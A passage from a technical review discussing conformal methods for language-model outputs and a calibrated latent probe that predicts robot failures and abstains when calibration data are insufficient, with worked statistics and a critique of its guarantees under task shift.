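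*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights continuously as traffic changes. It proves that under covariate shift, the gap between the actual rate of false output and the target shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Both methods concern a language model's answers, not a score for a concept in its internal state. One could apply them to a probe's classifications, but they would still need the assumption about labels. For a proxy readout, that assumption may depend on a part of the input that neither the readout nor the weights capture.

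### A probe that abstains

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to certifying a concept readout. It uses a probe to predict, from the internal state of a model that controls a robot, whether the robot is about to fail at its task. The user chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to detect in time. The method looks for a threshold at which calibration data support both targets with 90% confidence, and abstains if there is none.

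A small calibration set is enough to cause an abstention. Suppose the maximum false-alarm rate is 10% and the probe raises no false alarms in 21 successful attempts. A probe with a true rate of 10% would raise none 10.9% of the time, so the evidence isn't quite strong enough. With 22 attempts, that probability falls to 9.8%, and the threshold passes if it is the only one tested.

In simulation, the method abstained in four to seven of 14 runs, for false-alarm targets between 15% and 50%. In the remaining runs, it met both the false-alarm target and the detection target on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of those runs, depending on the target, and the detection target in 57% to 90%. A standard conformal method, which always returns a threshold, met the false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most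 21% on unfamiliar ones.

This comparison favours the new method because the new method's figures leave out the runs where it abstained, which were probably the hardest. The standard method also guarantees its false-alarm rate only on average over calibration sets, so some runs should exceed the target even without a shift.

The formal guarantee covers only familiar tasks. The decision to abstain is based on calibration attempts at those tasks, so it can reflect a weak probe or too little data, but not a later shift. An operator who moves the robot to a new task keeps the same threshold and gets no warning that the guarantee no longer applies.
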